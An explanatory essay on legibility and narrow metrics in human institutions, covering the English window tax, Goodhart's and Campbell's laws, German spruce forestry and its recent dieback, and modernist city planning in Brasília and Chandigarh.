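# Legibility, narrow metrics and the loss of unmeasured values in human institutions

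## Legibility, proxies and values left out of the count

Legibility, in the study of government, is the degree to which a distant authority can see, count and compare what it governs. A village is legible to a tax office in the capital if its fields appear on a survey map with an owner's name against each one. If the villagers divide the fields afresh every few years by spoken agreement, the office can tell very little about who farms what, although everyone in the village knows. Governments, armies and large companies need some legibility to do almost anything at a distance, and they get it by recording a few features of a place or a people and leaving out the rest. They then tend to pursue what they have recorded, and things that people valued but nobody recorded can suffer or disappear. Historians and social scientists have connected this pattern with some of the large failures of the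 past two and a half centuries, from German forestry to the Chinese famine of 1959–61 and the collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland. They disagree about how much of each failure it explains.

### Records that remake what they depict

The political scientist James C. Scott gave "legibility" its present meaning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). One example in its second chapter comes from the Philippines under Spanish rule. Most Filipinos had no inherited family name, and many shared baptismal names from a short list of saints, which caused little trouble among neighbours but made tax collection difficult. In November 1849 the governor, Narciso Clavería, ordered everyone to take a permanent Spanish surname. Local officials assigned the names from an alphabetical catalogue, a few pages to each town, and in some districts whole towns still have surnames that begin with the same letter.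 Schoolteachers had to forbid their pupils to use any other name, and officials had to refuse any document that used one. Clavería expected the new register to cost up to 20,000 pesos and to bring in at least 100,000 a year. Many local officials sent in incomplete returns or none, yet by the twentieth century the great majority of Filipinos bore the new names. Because clerks rarely wrote the old name beside the new one, the administration could no longer easily trace property and tax payments from before the change.

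Scott compares records of this kind to abridged maps. Like any map, they are selective, showing only the parts of life that interest the official who ordered them. But a state can also enforce its maps, and the place then starts to change to match them. Once courts recognize only the owner named in a land register, a neighbour who has always grazed a cow on that field loses any claim the courts would uphold, whether or not the surveyor intended it. In British India, Scott writes in his first chapter, a land settlement made the people who paid the land tax full owners, and millions of cultivators and labourers lost their customary rights to the land and its products.

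Legibility is not bad in itself. Scott credits it with vaccination campaigns and poor relief. He also reproduces a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in May 1941, under German occupation, with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. The map guided the round-up of the city's Jews, and the occupiers eventually deported some 65,000 of them. Scott notes that the same information could in principle have been used to feed them.

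Scott's other main term, high modernism, means uncritical confidence that planners can redesign society and nature on scientific lines. He regards it as a faith, distinct from science itself, that borrowed the prestige of science. He thinks its followers, who came from both the political left and right, too readily assumed that a plan that looked orderly would work. They also undervalued metis, his word for the practical knowledge that people gain by experience in one place. In his account, the worst disasters also required an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist it. Where planners had to bargain with organized citizens, high modernism could even spur reform.

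### Windows as a proxy for wealth

Authorities often cannot count what they want to know about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Scott describes a French tax on doors and windows, but its English counterpart left records good enough to test, and the economists Schwab and Oates (2014) tested them in *The Window Tax*.

The English crown wanted to tax households roughly by wealth. From 1662 it taxed hearths, but people resented having collectors come indoors to count them. In 1696 it turned to windows, which an assessor could count from the street. Windows were an unreliable measure of wealth from the start. Adam Smith noted that a country house renting for ten pounds a year might have more of them than a London house renting for five hundred. Owners could also get rid of windows easily. Under the rates of 1747, a house with nine windows or fewer paid no window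 tax, while a house with ten paid sixpence on each, so the tenth window cost its owner five shillings a year.

Schwab and Oates collected the tax records of 493 houses from 1747 to 1757, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. They found that 18.9% of the houses had exactly nine windows, against 4.3% with eight and 4.3% with ten. If owners had ignored the tax, the three shares should have been about equal. There was another spike at fourteen windows, just below the next step in the rates. In 1761 Parliament began to tax houses with eight or nine windows as well. In a second sample, of 170 houses from the following years, 28.2% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% of the earlier sample. The two samples come from different counties, which weakens the comparison a little, but a spike just below the new threshold is unlikely to be a coincidence.

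The households gave up light and air, which are unmeasured values, meaning things people care about that do not enter the measure being pursued. Doctors blamed the blocked windows for disease. In Carlisle in 1781, a doctor named John Heysham traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people to a house where six poor families had walled up every window they could spare. Typhus spreads by body lice, which nobody knew at the time, so the crowding may have mattered more than the blocked windows. Schwab and Oates also tried to estimate the loss. In their simulation, households that stopped at a threshold lost an amount equal to 62% of the tax they paid, in addition to the tax itself. Across all households the figure was about 14%. They call the estimate rough, and it depends on a guess about what a window cost. It values a window at what the occupant would have paid for it, so it also leaves out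 harm to others, such as a fever that spread to the neighbours.

A better proxy would have solved much of the problem, since a tax on the real value of houses gives nobody a reason to stop at nine windows. But Parliament's goal was also flawed. An incomplete objective counts some of what matters and gives the rest no weight, so the smallest gain in what it counts outweighs any loss of what it omits. Parliament was never quite so single-minded about revenue, but in wartime it came close. William Pitt's government raised the rates in 1784 and tripled them in 1797 to help pay for the wars with France, and the tax survived until 1851.

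### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two general statements about what happens to a measure under pressure date from the mid-1970s. They overlap, and people often treat them as the same law, but they arose from different problems.

Goodhart's law came out of a forecasting failure at the Bank of England. Around 1970 the Bank asked one of its economists, Charles Goodhart, to find out whether the amount of money people hold moves predictably with incomes and interest rates. It did, both for a narrow measure of money, M1, and for a broad one, £M3, which includes deposits that earn interest. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, since a stable relationship would let it control the amount of money through interest rates alone. Within a couple of years the equation for £M3 had broken down, though the one for M1 still worked. In his memoir *Whither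 Now?* (1997), Goodhart attributes the breakdown largely to banks competing for deposits once the limits were gone, paying much higher interest and making £M3 grow far faster than incomes could account for. Critics blamed lax policy instead. Goodhart then noticed that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its guide.

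Goodhart presented his law as a joke at a 1975 conference in Sydney, in a paper later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). "Goodhart's Law" stated that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a throwaway line based on only limited observation. The evidence was indeed thin. The years in question included an oil shock and a property crash. Each central bank had also chosen the measure with the best record up to then, and a record selected for being the best usually overstates how good the measure is. That would explain why the chosen measures disappointed, but not why they did worse than the ones passed over.

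The best-known version of Goodhart's law is later and broader than the original: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) traces the idea from Goodhart to Strathern through an essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin.

Campbell's law is named after Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes. He wrote in 1976 that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was set up to track. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one example, from Chicago, elaborate safeguards surrounded the counting of votes and very few surrounded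 the census, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and money had always depended on the vote, and until recently nobody had used the census for much.

The difference between Goodhart's and Campbell's laws matters for judging historical cases. Goodhart described a loss of information, which can happen without anyone cheating. Banks that paid more for deposits were doing ordinary business, yet the old link between money and incomes still broke. Campbell added that the measured activity can itself get worse. Neither law quite covers an incomplete objective, where the measure can stay accurate and officials can meet their target honestly while something that was never measured is ruined.

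### How an uncounted good disappears

There are at least five routes by which this happens, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

An authority may change what it measures to make it easier to measure. In many Russian villages before the revolution, each household farmed ten or fifteen narrow strips scattered across different soils, so that one bad patch could not ruin anybody. Tax officials could not keep track of who held which strips. In the village of Novoselok, one of Scott's examples, reformers replaced the strips with seventeen separate farms, each easy to map and tax, and tried to give every farm some meadow, ploughland and forest. But a property map did not show the protection that came from scattering the strips. Elsewhere, many farmers consolidated their land on paper and kept working the strips.

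People may also shift their effort to whatever earns a reward. Campbell cites the sociologist Peter Blau's research on government offices. When an employment office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff rushed interviews. When it rated them by how many people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

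Those placement figures could be true, and an outside auditor would have found nothing in them to correct. Falsified reports are a different problem, because they improve the number without improving the work it measures. Another sociologist, Jerome Skolnick, studied American police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false, and an auditor might catch them.

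People can meet a yearly target for a while by running down a stock. A stock is an amount that exists at one time, such as the fish in a sea, while a flow is an amount per year, such as the catch. Scott's introduction includes an example, though he uses it for another purpose. Taking honey from an old straw hive often meant destroying the colony, so a good harvest could be the colony's last. The frames of a modern hive let the keeper inspect the colony and leave it enough honey for the winter. Here, greater legibility protects the stock, because the keeper can check the condition of the colony as well as the size of the harvest.

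Finally, the measure may replace the goal in people's minds. Around 1970, a school programme in Texarkana paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. In their defence, they argued that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. It is hard to tell whether they believed this or just found it convenient. Strathern found a less scandalous case in British higher education, where auditors examined universities' arrangements for teaching more than the education students received.

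What the people in charge knew matters across all five routes. If they didn't know about a loss, the most they can fairly be blamed for is not looking harder. In other cases they know about the loss and ignore it. Surveyors who marked a field as wheat knew that villagers also took straw, rabbits and mushrooms from it, but these uses would have complicated the tax formula. Scott describes them as "not so much unknown as ignored". In still other cases, someone weighs a known loss and accepts it because the gain seems worth it. The same policy can move between these categories. The Parliament of 1696 meant the window tax to last three years and may not have foreseen that people would build houses around it. By 1819 officials knew enough to remit the tax for people who had reopened their windows in fear of contagion, but they still kept the tax. Much of the burden of that decision fell on poor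 tenants, because assessors treated a building of two flats with six windows each as a single house with twelve.

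## Forests replanted for timber yield in the German states

Scott opens his first chapter with the state forests of Prussia and Saxony, where officials learned between about 1765 and 1800 to manage woodland by calculation. Foresters in France, the United States and British India later adopted their methods. Villagers certainly lost a great deal when the forests changed, but the evidence that the trees themselves grew worse is much weaker, and some evidence suggests otherwise. The story, which Scott offers as a parable, therefore does not prove that a forest simplified for timber will eventually fail even at producing timber.

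### From coloured nails to straight rows

Under the older system, a forester divided a wood into equal plots, one for each year the trees needed to grow, and cut one plot a year. The plots rarely held equal amounts of wood. Maps were poor and the most valuable large trees were unevenly distributed, so finance officials could not predict what the next year's cut would earn.

Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a more exact count. Assistants walked side by side across a carefully surveyed sample plot and marked every tree with a nail, using a different colour for each of five tree sizes. Each assistant started with a known number of nails of each colour, so subtracting the leftover nails gave the number of trees of each size. The plot was typical of the forest, so foresters could scale the counts up to the whole forest and, given a price for each size, estimate its value.

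To convert a count of trees into a volume of wood, mathematicians treated each trunk as a cone, whose volume is one third of its base area times its height. By that rule, a trunk 40 centimetres across at the base and 30 metres tall holds about 1.26 cubic metres. Real trunks only roughly resemble cones, so foresters checked the calculations against sample trees. This gave them a *Normalbaum*, or standard tree, for each size class, with a known volume of saleable wood.

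Foresters then developed yield tables, which list how much wood a hectare of one species should hold at each age, on better and worse ground. To use one, a forester needs the age and height of a stand, a patch of trees managed as a unit. Trees of the same age are taller on better ground, so the forester can use the two figures to find the right column and read off the stand's present volume and expected growth.

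A forester could also use the tables to work out how much to cut. Suppose a forest has 800 hectares of spruce that mature at eighty years, with ten hectares of every age from one to eighty. If the forester fells the ten oldest hectares each year and replants them, the mix of ages stays the same and the harvest never falls. At 700 cubic metres per hectare, the forest yields 7,000 cubic metres a year. Foresters called this sustained yield, and it was a serious attempt to stop rulers from depleting their forests. They measured the standing wood and limited the cut to what growth could replace, but they had no similar measure for the soil.

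An old wood fitted the tables badly because it mixed oak, beech, hornbeam and lime of all ages. Foresters therefore cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. The historian Henry Lowood, whom Scott quotes, wrote that these forests turned the standard tree "from abstraction to reality". A crew with little training could look after such a forest by following written rules. Merchants got logs of uniform size, and researchers could test a fertilizer on stands that otherwise hardly differed.

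Foresters favoured Norway spruce, which is hardy, grows fast and has valuable wood. They originally saw it as a way to restore worn-out mixed woods, but the first crop made so much money that few went back to mixtures. Woods that had been about three-quarters broadleaved gave way to forests of mostly spruce or Scots pine.

Discounting also favored fast-growing trees such as spruce. In 1849 the forester Martin Faustmann published a formula that values forest land by discounting all its future harvests to the present. At 3% interest, wood that will sell for 100 thalers in eighty years is worth a little over nine thalers today, and less than three if the sale is 120 years away. Oak harvested at 120 years would therefore have to sell for more than three times as much as spruce harvested at eighty to compete. Max Pressler, who taught at the Saxon forestry academy in Tharandt, campaigned for this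 method from the 1850s. Other foresters, who also relied on calculation, opposed it for decades because they wanted to maximize steady income from the forest as a whole.

### What villagers lost

The old woods had supplied people nearby with much more than timber. Scott lists leaves for fodder, branches for fences, hop poles and kindling, bark for tanning and medicine, and fruit for people and animals. Villagers grazed livestock under the trees and made charcoal there. They raked leaves and needles for their animals' winter bedding, then spread the soiled litter on their fields as manure. A dense stand of young spruce is too dark for much grass to grow and produces no acorns or beechnuts.

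Villagers lost some of these goods through the law and others through the choice of tree. In 1842 Karl Marx, then a journalist in Cologne, attacked a Rhineland bill that would punish the gathering of fallen wood as theft. Even a village that won such a dispute could lose out, because the right to graze animals was of little use where nothing grew for them to eat. Scott calls the single-species forest a disaster for the peasants. He gives no total for the loss, which would be hard to calculate because most of the goods never reached a market.

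Officials almost certainly knew about these uses, since they tried hard to stop them. But guards could not police large forests, and Scott notes that people kept grazing animals, taking firewood and making charcoal in ways that prevented foresters from carrying out their plans.

Litter raking moved nutrients from the forest to the fields year after year, so trees on raked ground grew more slowly. Foresters who tried to stop it were protecting their timber at the expense of poor farmers, but they were also protecting the soil.

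### Whether the second crop grew worse

Scott's account of what happened next relies heavily on a 1968 passage by the German forester Richard Plochmann. Many pure stands of spruce grew superbly in the first generation and less well after that. Plochmann described a drop, over two or three generations of pure spruce, of one or two site classes (the grades in a yield table that run from good ground to poor). He called this "a well known and frequently observed fact" and equated it with "a production loss of 20 to 30 percent".

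According to Plochmann, the first spruces planted on former broadleaved land sent their roots down channels left by the old trees and fed on the humus from their leaves. The next generation had neither advantage. Its roots stayed shallow, and the slow-rotting spruce needles built up an acid layer that leached the soil. Scott concludes that the first crop had used up fertility that the old forest had built up. If so, foresters who cut no more wood than the forest grew were still depleting the soil's fertility, which they did not measure.

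The mechanism is plausible, but the passage gives no plots or measurements to support the percentage. The best-known early evidence is Eilhard Wiedemann's 1923 study of falling spruce growth at the middle and lower elevations of the Saxon state forests. Significant areas of second- and third-generation spruce were growing poorly and looked unhealthy. Researchers later blamed insects, air pollution, monoculture and intensive management in general.

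In *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, a review of this and other cases for the 1997 World Forestry Congress, the British plantation specialist Julian Evans concluded that much of the Saxon trouble arose because foresters had planted spruce on unsuitable sites. The elevations in Wiedemann's title fit that reading, since spruce in Central Europe grows naturally in cool, wet uplands. The method is still partly to blame, because foresters who prefer one species nearly everywhere will plant some of it in the wrong places. But if Evans is right, the main mistake was planting spruce on those slopes at all, and a first crop there was at risk as well as a second.

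Evans was firmer in *Evidence of productivity changes*, a later review for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. Investigations after the 1920s had not confirmed an extensive problem in Europe, where forests were generally growing faster than fifty years earlier. Evans also noted that researchers had mostly compared successive generations of trees where somebody was already worried about yields, so the older published cases are biased towards problems. There is little evidence either way, however. Few foresters kept records from one generation to the next, and Evans found only a handful of major studies worldwide.

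Some of those studies found large losses. In South Australia, the second crop of radiata pine grew about 30% less than the first, close to Plochmann's figure for spruce. Researchers attributed the loss to weeds and to burning and rough clearance after felling, which destroyed organic matter. Once foresters changed these practices and planted better stock, later crops outgrew the first. In Swaziland, Evans followed three generations of pine across a 62,000-hectare forest that was unfertilized and managed as intensively as any. Yields held steady or rose on most of the land. On the 13% with phosphate-poor soils, the second crop did worse than the first, but the third did no worse than the second. In Chinese fir plantations, where workers removed nearly all the organic matter after felling, yields apparently fell by about 10% between the first and second crops and by up to another 40% by the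 third.

These cases involve different trees and climates, so they don't establish what happened in Saxony, but they make it hard to believe that planting one species repeatedly is enough to exhaust the soil. Soil type mattered, and so did what workers did with the branches and litter.

Permanent plots in southwestern Sweden allow a direct comparison between two generations of spruce. They lie within a very uniform area of about 100 hectares that has been forested for centuries. The first generation grew mostly between 1880 and 1919, and the second between 1950 and 1989. Over their first forty years, the second-generation stands produced 40% more wood than the first, whereas Plochmann's rule would have predicted a fall. Their dominant trees were also about 20% taller at age forty.

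The rise was smaller on Central European plots with even longer records. In *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014) analysed 36 spruce and 22 beech plots that foresters had measured ten to twenty times since the 1870s. All were single-species, even-aged stands of the kind scientific forestry favoured. Between 1960 and 2000, annual volume growth at a given stand age rose by 10% for spruce and 30% for beech. Growth and standing volume after 1960 exceeded the range in the standard yield tables by 50 to 100%. The tables had become poor guides because they were based on constant growing conditions, and conditions had improved.

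Pretzsch and colleagues left out plots that storms or bark beetles had disturbed, so their results cover how fast intact stands grow and cannot be used to judge how likely a stand is to survive. The growth data from both the Swedish and the Central European plots are hard to reconcile with a general fall in spruce yields of 20 to 30%.

### Why faster growth does not clear the soil

Spruce may still have damaged the soil even as it grew faster. A tree's growth depends on the soil, the air, the weather and how foresters treat the site, and all of these changed between the first generation and the second. Pretzsch and colleagues put atmospheric carbon dioxide at about 295 parts per million in 1900 and 390 in 2010. Over roughly the same period, nitrogen deposited from the air, mainly from exhaust gases and farming, rose from about 2.5 kilograms per hectare a year to more than 9. The growing season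 lengthened by 22 days at the weather stations they used.

Suppose that spruce had reduced the productivity of the soil by 15%, while changes in air and climate had raised growth by 30%. A forester would measure a rise in growth of about 10%, which is what Pretzsch and colleagues found for spruce. The forester would measure the same rise if the soil had lost nothing and changes in air and climate had raised growth by 10%, so measurements of the trees alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

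A growth model gave Pretzsch and colleagues only limited help in explaining the faster growth. When they changed only the climate, from that of 1901–1930 to that of 1981–2010, the simulated stands held less wood, especially the spruce. The model reproduced the faster growth only when they added the changes in the air. This points to carbon dioxide and nitrogen as a large part of the cause, although the paper's summary attributes the growth mainly to warmth and longer seasons. The larger gain in beech could mean that the soil held spruce back, or equally that beech makes better use of the new conditions.

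The end of litter raking also makes the starting point uncertain. Where villagers had raked a wood for generations, the first spruces grew on soil already short of nutrients. Once the raking stopped, the soil could begin to recover under almost any tree. Evans lists the end of raking among the reasons for faster growth in Europe, alongside carbon dioxide, nitrogen and better planting stock. Some of the improvement between generations of trees may therefore be recovery from raking, and that recovery would hide a modest loss due to spruce.

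A cleaner test would compare spruce grown after spruce with spruce grown after beech, on matched soils and in the same years. Few such pairs are available, so Plochmann's figure may well be right for particular places, and spruce yields today may be lower than they would have been after a broadleaved crop. But the long records contradict the simpler claim that output fell across the region.

### Waldsterben

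The word *Waldsterben* (forest death) became famous in the early 1980s in an argument about air pollution, although Scott writes that it entered German to describe the worst cases of this decline. In 1981 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that acid rain was killing German forests. He thought that sulphur and nitrogen compounds from chimneys and exhausts were acidifying the soil, which then released aluminium in a form that harms roots. That November the magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a cover story on the dying woods. In 1983 West Germany ordered large power stations to cut their sulphur emissions, and in 1984 it began an annual national survey of tree crowns, which continues today.

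The forests did not die on the scale many people feared, but whole stands died on some high ground, notably in the Ore Mountains on the border between Saxony and what is now the Czech Republic. Pretzsch and colleagues were surprised to find that growth had increased during the acid-rain decades, and suggest that the pollution mainly hit mountain tops and rarely reached lowland forests like those they studied. Lower chimney emissions may have prevented some of the feared damage, and some forecasts were probably too gloomy from the start.

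Spruce monoculture was a secondary cause of Waldsterben ("forest death"). Conifers keep their needles in winter and capture more air pollution than bare broadleaved trees, so a region full of spruce takes in more acid. But people also worried about fir, beech and oak, and the government targeted pollution from power stations. The term's fame is not evidence that a second crop of spruce grows worse than the first.

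### What historians and early foresters add

Historians also dispute the wood shortage that supposedly made the new forestry necessary. Scott reports that officials of the late eighteenth century became aware of a growing shortage and feared that it would cut revenue and drive peasants to poach. Joachim Radkau has argued since the 1980s that much of the alarm was useful to the people who raised it, because a predicted shortage gave rulers a reason to restrict villagers and increase their control of the forests. Paul Warde has compared such fears with the state of European woodland over several centuries and treats shortage as regional. Firewood was expensive to haul over land, so one district could run short while another had plenty. Both views allow for real hardship in some places, but they weaken the case that a general emergency left the German states no choice.

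Foresters also disagreed about monoculture much earlier than the parable suggests. Richard Hölzl, a historian of German forestry, has traced warnings about disease and impoverished soil under single-species stands back to the 1880s. In 1886 Karl Gayer, a professor of forestry in Munich, published a book in favour of mixed forest. By the early 1920s some German foresters were promoting the *Dauerwald*, or permanent forest, in which workers fell single trees, let the gaps reseed and never clear the whole stand.

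Henrik Hesselman, a Swedish forest scientist who toured the continent in 1921, sympathized with them. He contrasted a "mathematical" forestry, concerned only with figures and yields, with a "biological" one that started from the soil of each site. He called spruce plantations on old beech land in southern Sweden "abominations". But he also wanted Swedish forests to produce more wood. He supported clear-cutting in the far north because he thought the soil there needed sunlight, and he recommended mixed stands partly because broadleaf litter acts as a fertilizer.

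Hesselman also wanted to maximize timber, but he concluded that single-species stands were a poor way to do it in many places. A forester could therefore reject monoculture without giving any weight to grazing, mushrooms or songbirds, so the narrow goal is not solely to blame for it. Foresters who stayed with spruce were often planning over a shorter period or assuming a higher interest rate, or simply liked the look of order. Scott describes foresters inspecting their woods like officers inspecting troops on parade, and a guard whose section looked untidy could expect trouble.

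Critics of the plantations held professorships and published freely. German foresters were also among the first to try to repair the damage to wildlife in their plantations. They put up nest boxes to replace hollow trees, brought back several species of spiders, and raised ant colonies that schoolchildren helped to tend. But a crop of spruce takes about eighty years to mature, so the people who planted the first generation never saw the second mature, and the first kept making money. The people in charge had access to information about the harm, but it arrived slowly and acting on it was expensive.

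### The spruce dieback since 2018

The critics' warning about risk has held up better than their warning about yields. Survey teams measure more than 520,000 trees about once a decade for Germany's national forest inventory. *Älter, vielfältiger, aber keine CO2-Senke mehr* (2024), a summary by the Thünen-Institut, the federal research institute that coordinates the inventory, reports that spruce lost around 460,000 hectares, about a sixth of its area, between 2012 and 2022. The institute attributes the loss to storms, drought and a mass outbreak of bark beetles. Annual wood growth fell by 16%, partly for the same reasons and partly because the forest had aged.

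The founders of scientific forestry wanted above all to know in advance how much wood they would harvest each year. But in 2020 alone, foresters felled 60.1 million cubic metres of damaged timber that they had not planned to cut, nearly three-quarters of that year's harvest.

Drought was the main trigger. A healthy spruce can drown a few beetles in resin as they bore into it, but a tree short of water produces less resin, and in a warm summer the beetles can raise an extra brood. When there are enough beetles, they kill healthy trees too. The large losses followed the dry years of 2018 to 2020 and 2022, in stands that had mostly survived for decades.

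Drought has also damaged oak and beech, which are not usually associated with trees planted in straight rows. The Thünen-Institut's *Für die Erholung der Bäume reicht der Regen nicht mehr aus* (2025) reports that 51% of oaks had clearly thinned crowns in the 2024 annual survey, and that two wet years had not brought a recovery. Berger's *Dem Wald geht's wieder schlechter* (November 2026) reported that beech and oak were suffering particularly from heat and drought in North Rhine-Westphalia. The same month, Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Ministerin Gentges warnt vor Waldschäden* (2026) described record crown thinning and badly damaged beeches in Baden-Württemberg.

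The 2025 national survey, which the agriculture ministry published in May 2026, found that only 21% of trees had no crown thinning, compared with about 40% in the 1980s. The ministry announced that the forest's condition had stabilized, and fewer trees had died than the year before. *Man sieht den Wald ohne Bäume nicht* (Uhlmann 2026), a report in the left-wing newspaper *junge Welt*, called this whitewashing because more than a third of trees have had clearly thinned crowns every year since 2019. The figures fit both descriptions, since the forest was no longer getting rapidly worse but had not recovered.

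The survey can make spruce look healthier than it is. When a dead tree drops out of the sample, the average condition improves even though no remaining tree is healthier. *WZE-Ergebnisse für alle Baumarten*, from the regional forest research institute NW-FVA, reports that Saxony-Anhalt has lost so many spruces that the sample has been too small for a reliable estimate since 2023. The loss of spruce area recorded in the national inventory is a better guide to what happened.

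A stand with thin crowns is also far from dead. *Waldökosystembericht 2026* (Ibisch, Welle and colleagues, 2026) is a satellite-based report on the condition of German forests. In a press release linked from Clean Energy Wire's *Germany to "future-proof" its increasingly fragile forests* (2026), Greenpeace, one of the groups behind the report, called broadleaved forests strikingly stable after ten years of climate stress. So drought weakened most kinds of tree, but it destroyed spruce stands on a far larger scale than beech or oak, both of which gained in share between the two inventories.

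It is harder to say how much of that difference comes from monoculture and how much from the species and its site. If monoculture had been the main cause, pine should have fared worse than spruce, because 39% of pine forests were unmixed in 2022, compared with 25% of spruce forests. But pine lost 41,000 hectares, less than 2% of its area. Pine has deeper roots and tolerates dry, sandy ground, while spruce has shallow roots and foresters had planted it at elevations far below its natural range. The species and its site probably mattered more than whether other trees grew in the same stand.

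The comparison has two weaknesses. The inventory counts a stand as mixed if a second kind of tree covers as little as a tenth of it, so a "mixed" spruce forest can be nine-tenths spruce. The purest spruce stands may also have died first, which would make the spruce forests that survived to 2022 look more mixed than those of 2012. Site conditions don't fully explain the deaths either, because beetles also killed most of the older spruces in the Harz mountains, where spruce grows naturally near the summits.

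Monoculture mattered most once the beetles had begun to spread, because a large block of mature spruce gives them new hosts in every direction. They leave no trees standing in such a block, whereas a stand that was half beech is thinner but still a forest. Even a well-mixed forest would have lost many spruces after 2018, but far less of it would have become bare ground.

German forestry policy now favours mixed forests. The agriculture minister, Alois Rainer, wants forests that are productive and rich in species, and Clean Energy Wire reports that the government will prepare a forest policy plan by the end of 2027. Much of the change is happening without planting. Young trees are growing on about three million hectares, and on 91% of that area they seeded themselves.

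## Cities redesigned for visible order

Scott compares Brasília, the capital that Brazil built on an empty plateau in the late 1950s, to a scientific forest, because its planners also replaced a complex system with one simple enough to direct from above. Foresters mostly wanted timber, but the planners of modern cities wanted to improve residents' lives. The slums of the early twentieth century were dark, crowded and full of tuberculosis, and reformers had good reason to want them gone. Planners began with a short list of what a person needs from a city.

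### Light, air and moving traffic

The most influential list came from the Swiss-French architect Le Corbusier and from CIAM, an association of modernist architects he helped found in 1928. As Scott describes it in his fourth chapter, Le Corbusier planned for a standard human being who needed fixed amounts of floor space, fresh air, sunlight and open space, along with a set of basic services. Tall apartment blocks would free the ground for parks and fast roads. Housing, work, recreation and traffic would each have their own space, and central services would take over shopping and cooking, as in a hotel. Le Corbusier said almost nothing about what residents might want to do together.

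Scott accepts that such a city would have been far healthier than the slums. Planners could measure every item on the list, and keeping functions apart made the arithmetic easier. A planner can work out the floor space for a district of shops from the number of customers, and an engineer can work out how many cars per hour a road can carry if it is used only by cars. A street with flats above a bakery and a bar, and children playing outside, has too many variables for either calculation.

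Le Corbusier deliberately left street life out of his plans. He called for "the death of the street", thought undisciplined crowds pitiful and complained that slums were hard to police. Like other high modernists, he trusted a plan that looked orderly, so he could judge a city from a drawing without consulting its residents.

### Brasília and the settlements around it

Juscelino Kubitschek, Brazil's president from 1956 to 1961, promised the country fifty years of progress in five and made a new capital his first priority. Lucio Costa drew the plan and Oscar Niemeyer designed the main buildings, both following CIAM's principles. The site was nearly 1,000 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. The state owned all of the land, so the architects had no landowners to bargain with.

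Most residents of the planned city were to live in *superquadras*, groups of apartment blocks with about 360 flats and 1,500 to 2,500 people. Each superquadra had a nursery and a primary school, and every four shared a secondary school, a cinema, a social club, sports facilities and shops. People of different ranks lived in much the same kind of flat. Each resident had 25 square metres of green space, which met a UNESCO standard. The city had no traffic jams.

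People who moved to Brasília from older cities complained that it had no street corners. Scott relies on the anthropologist James Holston, who described the traditional Brazilian square as a "public visiting room" where children played and adults ran into friends. In Brasília, people usually had to arrange to meet, at home or at work. The first residents coined a mock illness, *brasilite*, for the effect of living without the chance conversations and flirtations of the street. Holston also asked a class of nine-year-olds, most of whom lived in superquadras, to draw a home. Every child drew a detached house with a pitched roof. Children in many countries draw that house whatever kind of home they live in, so the residents' complaints are better evidence than the drawings.

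The plan also made little provision for the people who built the city. More than 60,000 workers came, and the government expected them to leave when they finished. They soon outgrew their temporary camp, squatted on nearby land and organized to demand services and legal title. Politicians wanted their votes, and many of the settlements survived. By 1980, 75% of Brasília's population lived in places the planners had not anticipated, while the planned city held less than half of the 557,000 people they had projected. Poorer workers commuted long distances to the centre. Many wealthy residents also abandoned the plan and built private houses and clubs.

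Scott argues that Brasília's orderly centre needed its disorderly edge. It did need the labour, since a city designed for civil servants still requires builders and cleaners. But migrants were settling on the outskirts of most large Brazilian cities in those decades, including cities with conventional streets. The immediate cause of Brasília's outer settlements was a failure to house the workforce, which planners could have corrected without giving up any superquadras. The planned city has not emptied, either. UNESCO made it a World Heritage Site in 1987, and many families in the outer settlements could not afford a flat there. Government jobs nearby account for some of the demand, but the prices still suggest that people want to live there.

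Le Corbusier had a more direct role in Chandigarh, the new capital of the Indian state of Punjab, where he took over a half-finished plan in the early 1950s. He replaced crowded bazaars with huge squares, and the authorities kept street traders out of the centre. When Scott wrote, the squares were largely empty, and an unplanned city had grown at the edges of Chandigarh too.

### Jane Jacobs and the watched street

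Jane Jacobs, a New York journalist and campaigner, made the best-known case against this kind of planning in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961). One of her examples is a rectangular lawn that tenants despised at a new housing project in East Harlem. The authorities had moved them from their old neighbourhoods to a place where they could not buy a newspaper or a cup of coffee, or borrow fifty cents, and they saw the lawn as an insult. Jacobs thought planners had confused looking orderly with working well. Something that works well can look chaotic, as the inside of an aircraft engine does to anyone who does not know what the parts do.

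Jacobs begins her explanation of how a busy street stays safe with its mixture of uses. Shops, bars, workplaces and homes bring people out at different hours. Shopkeepers are there all day, know many passers-by and lose trade if the street becomes dangerous, so they keep an eye on it. Residents watch from their windows because there is something to see. These "eyes on the street" make it safer, which brings more people out. Jacobs once saw a man trying to coax a small girl to go with him. Before Jacobs could decide what to do, the butcher's wife, a delicatessen owner, two drinkers from a bar and several others had come out to watch. The man turned out to be the girl's father, but the onlookers would have stopped an abduction.

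The same delicatessen owner kept a drawer of keys that neighbours left for their visitors. Few of these neighbours were the owner's close friends, and Jacobs thought that was part of the arrangement's value, because residents could trust a shopkeeper with a key without owing anything more. The shopkeeper's knowledge of who belonged on the street, a form of metis, did not appear on any plan, so a planner who moved the shops to a separate district would notice only that residents had to walk slightly further for groceries.

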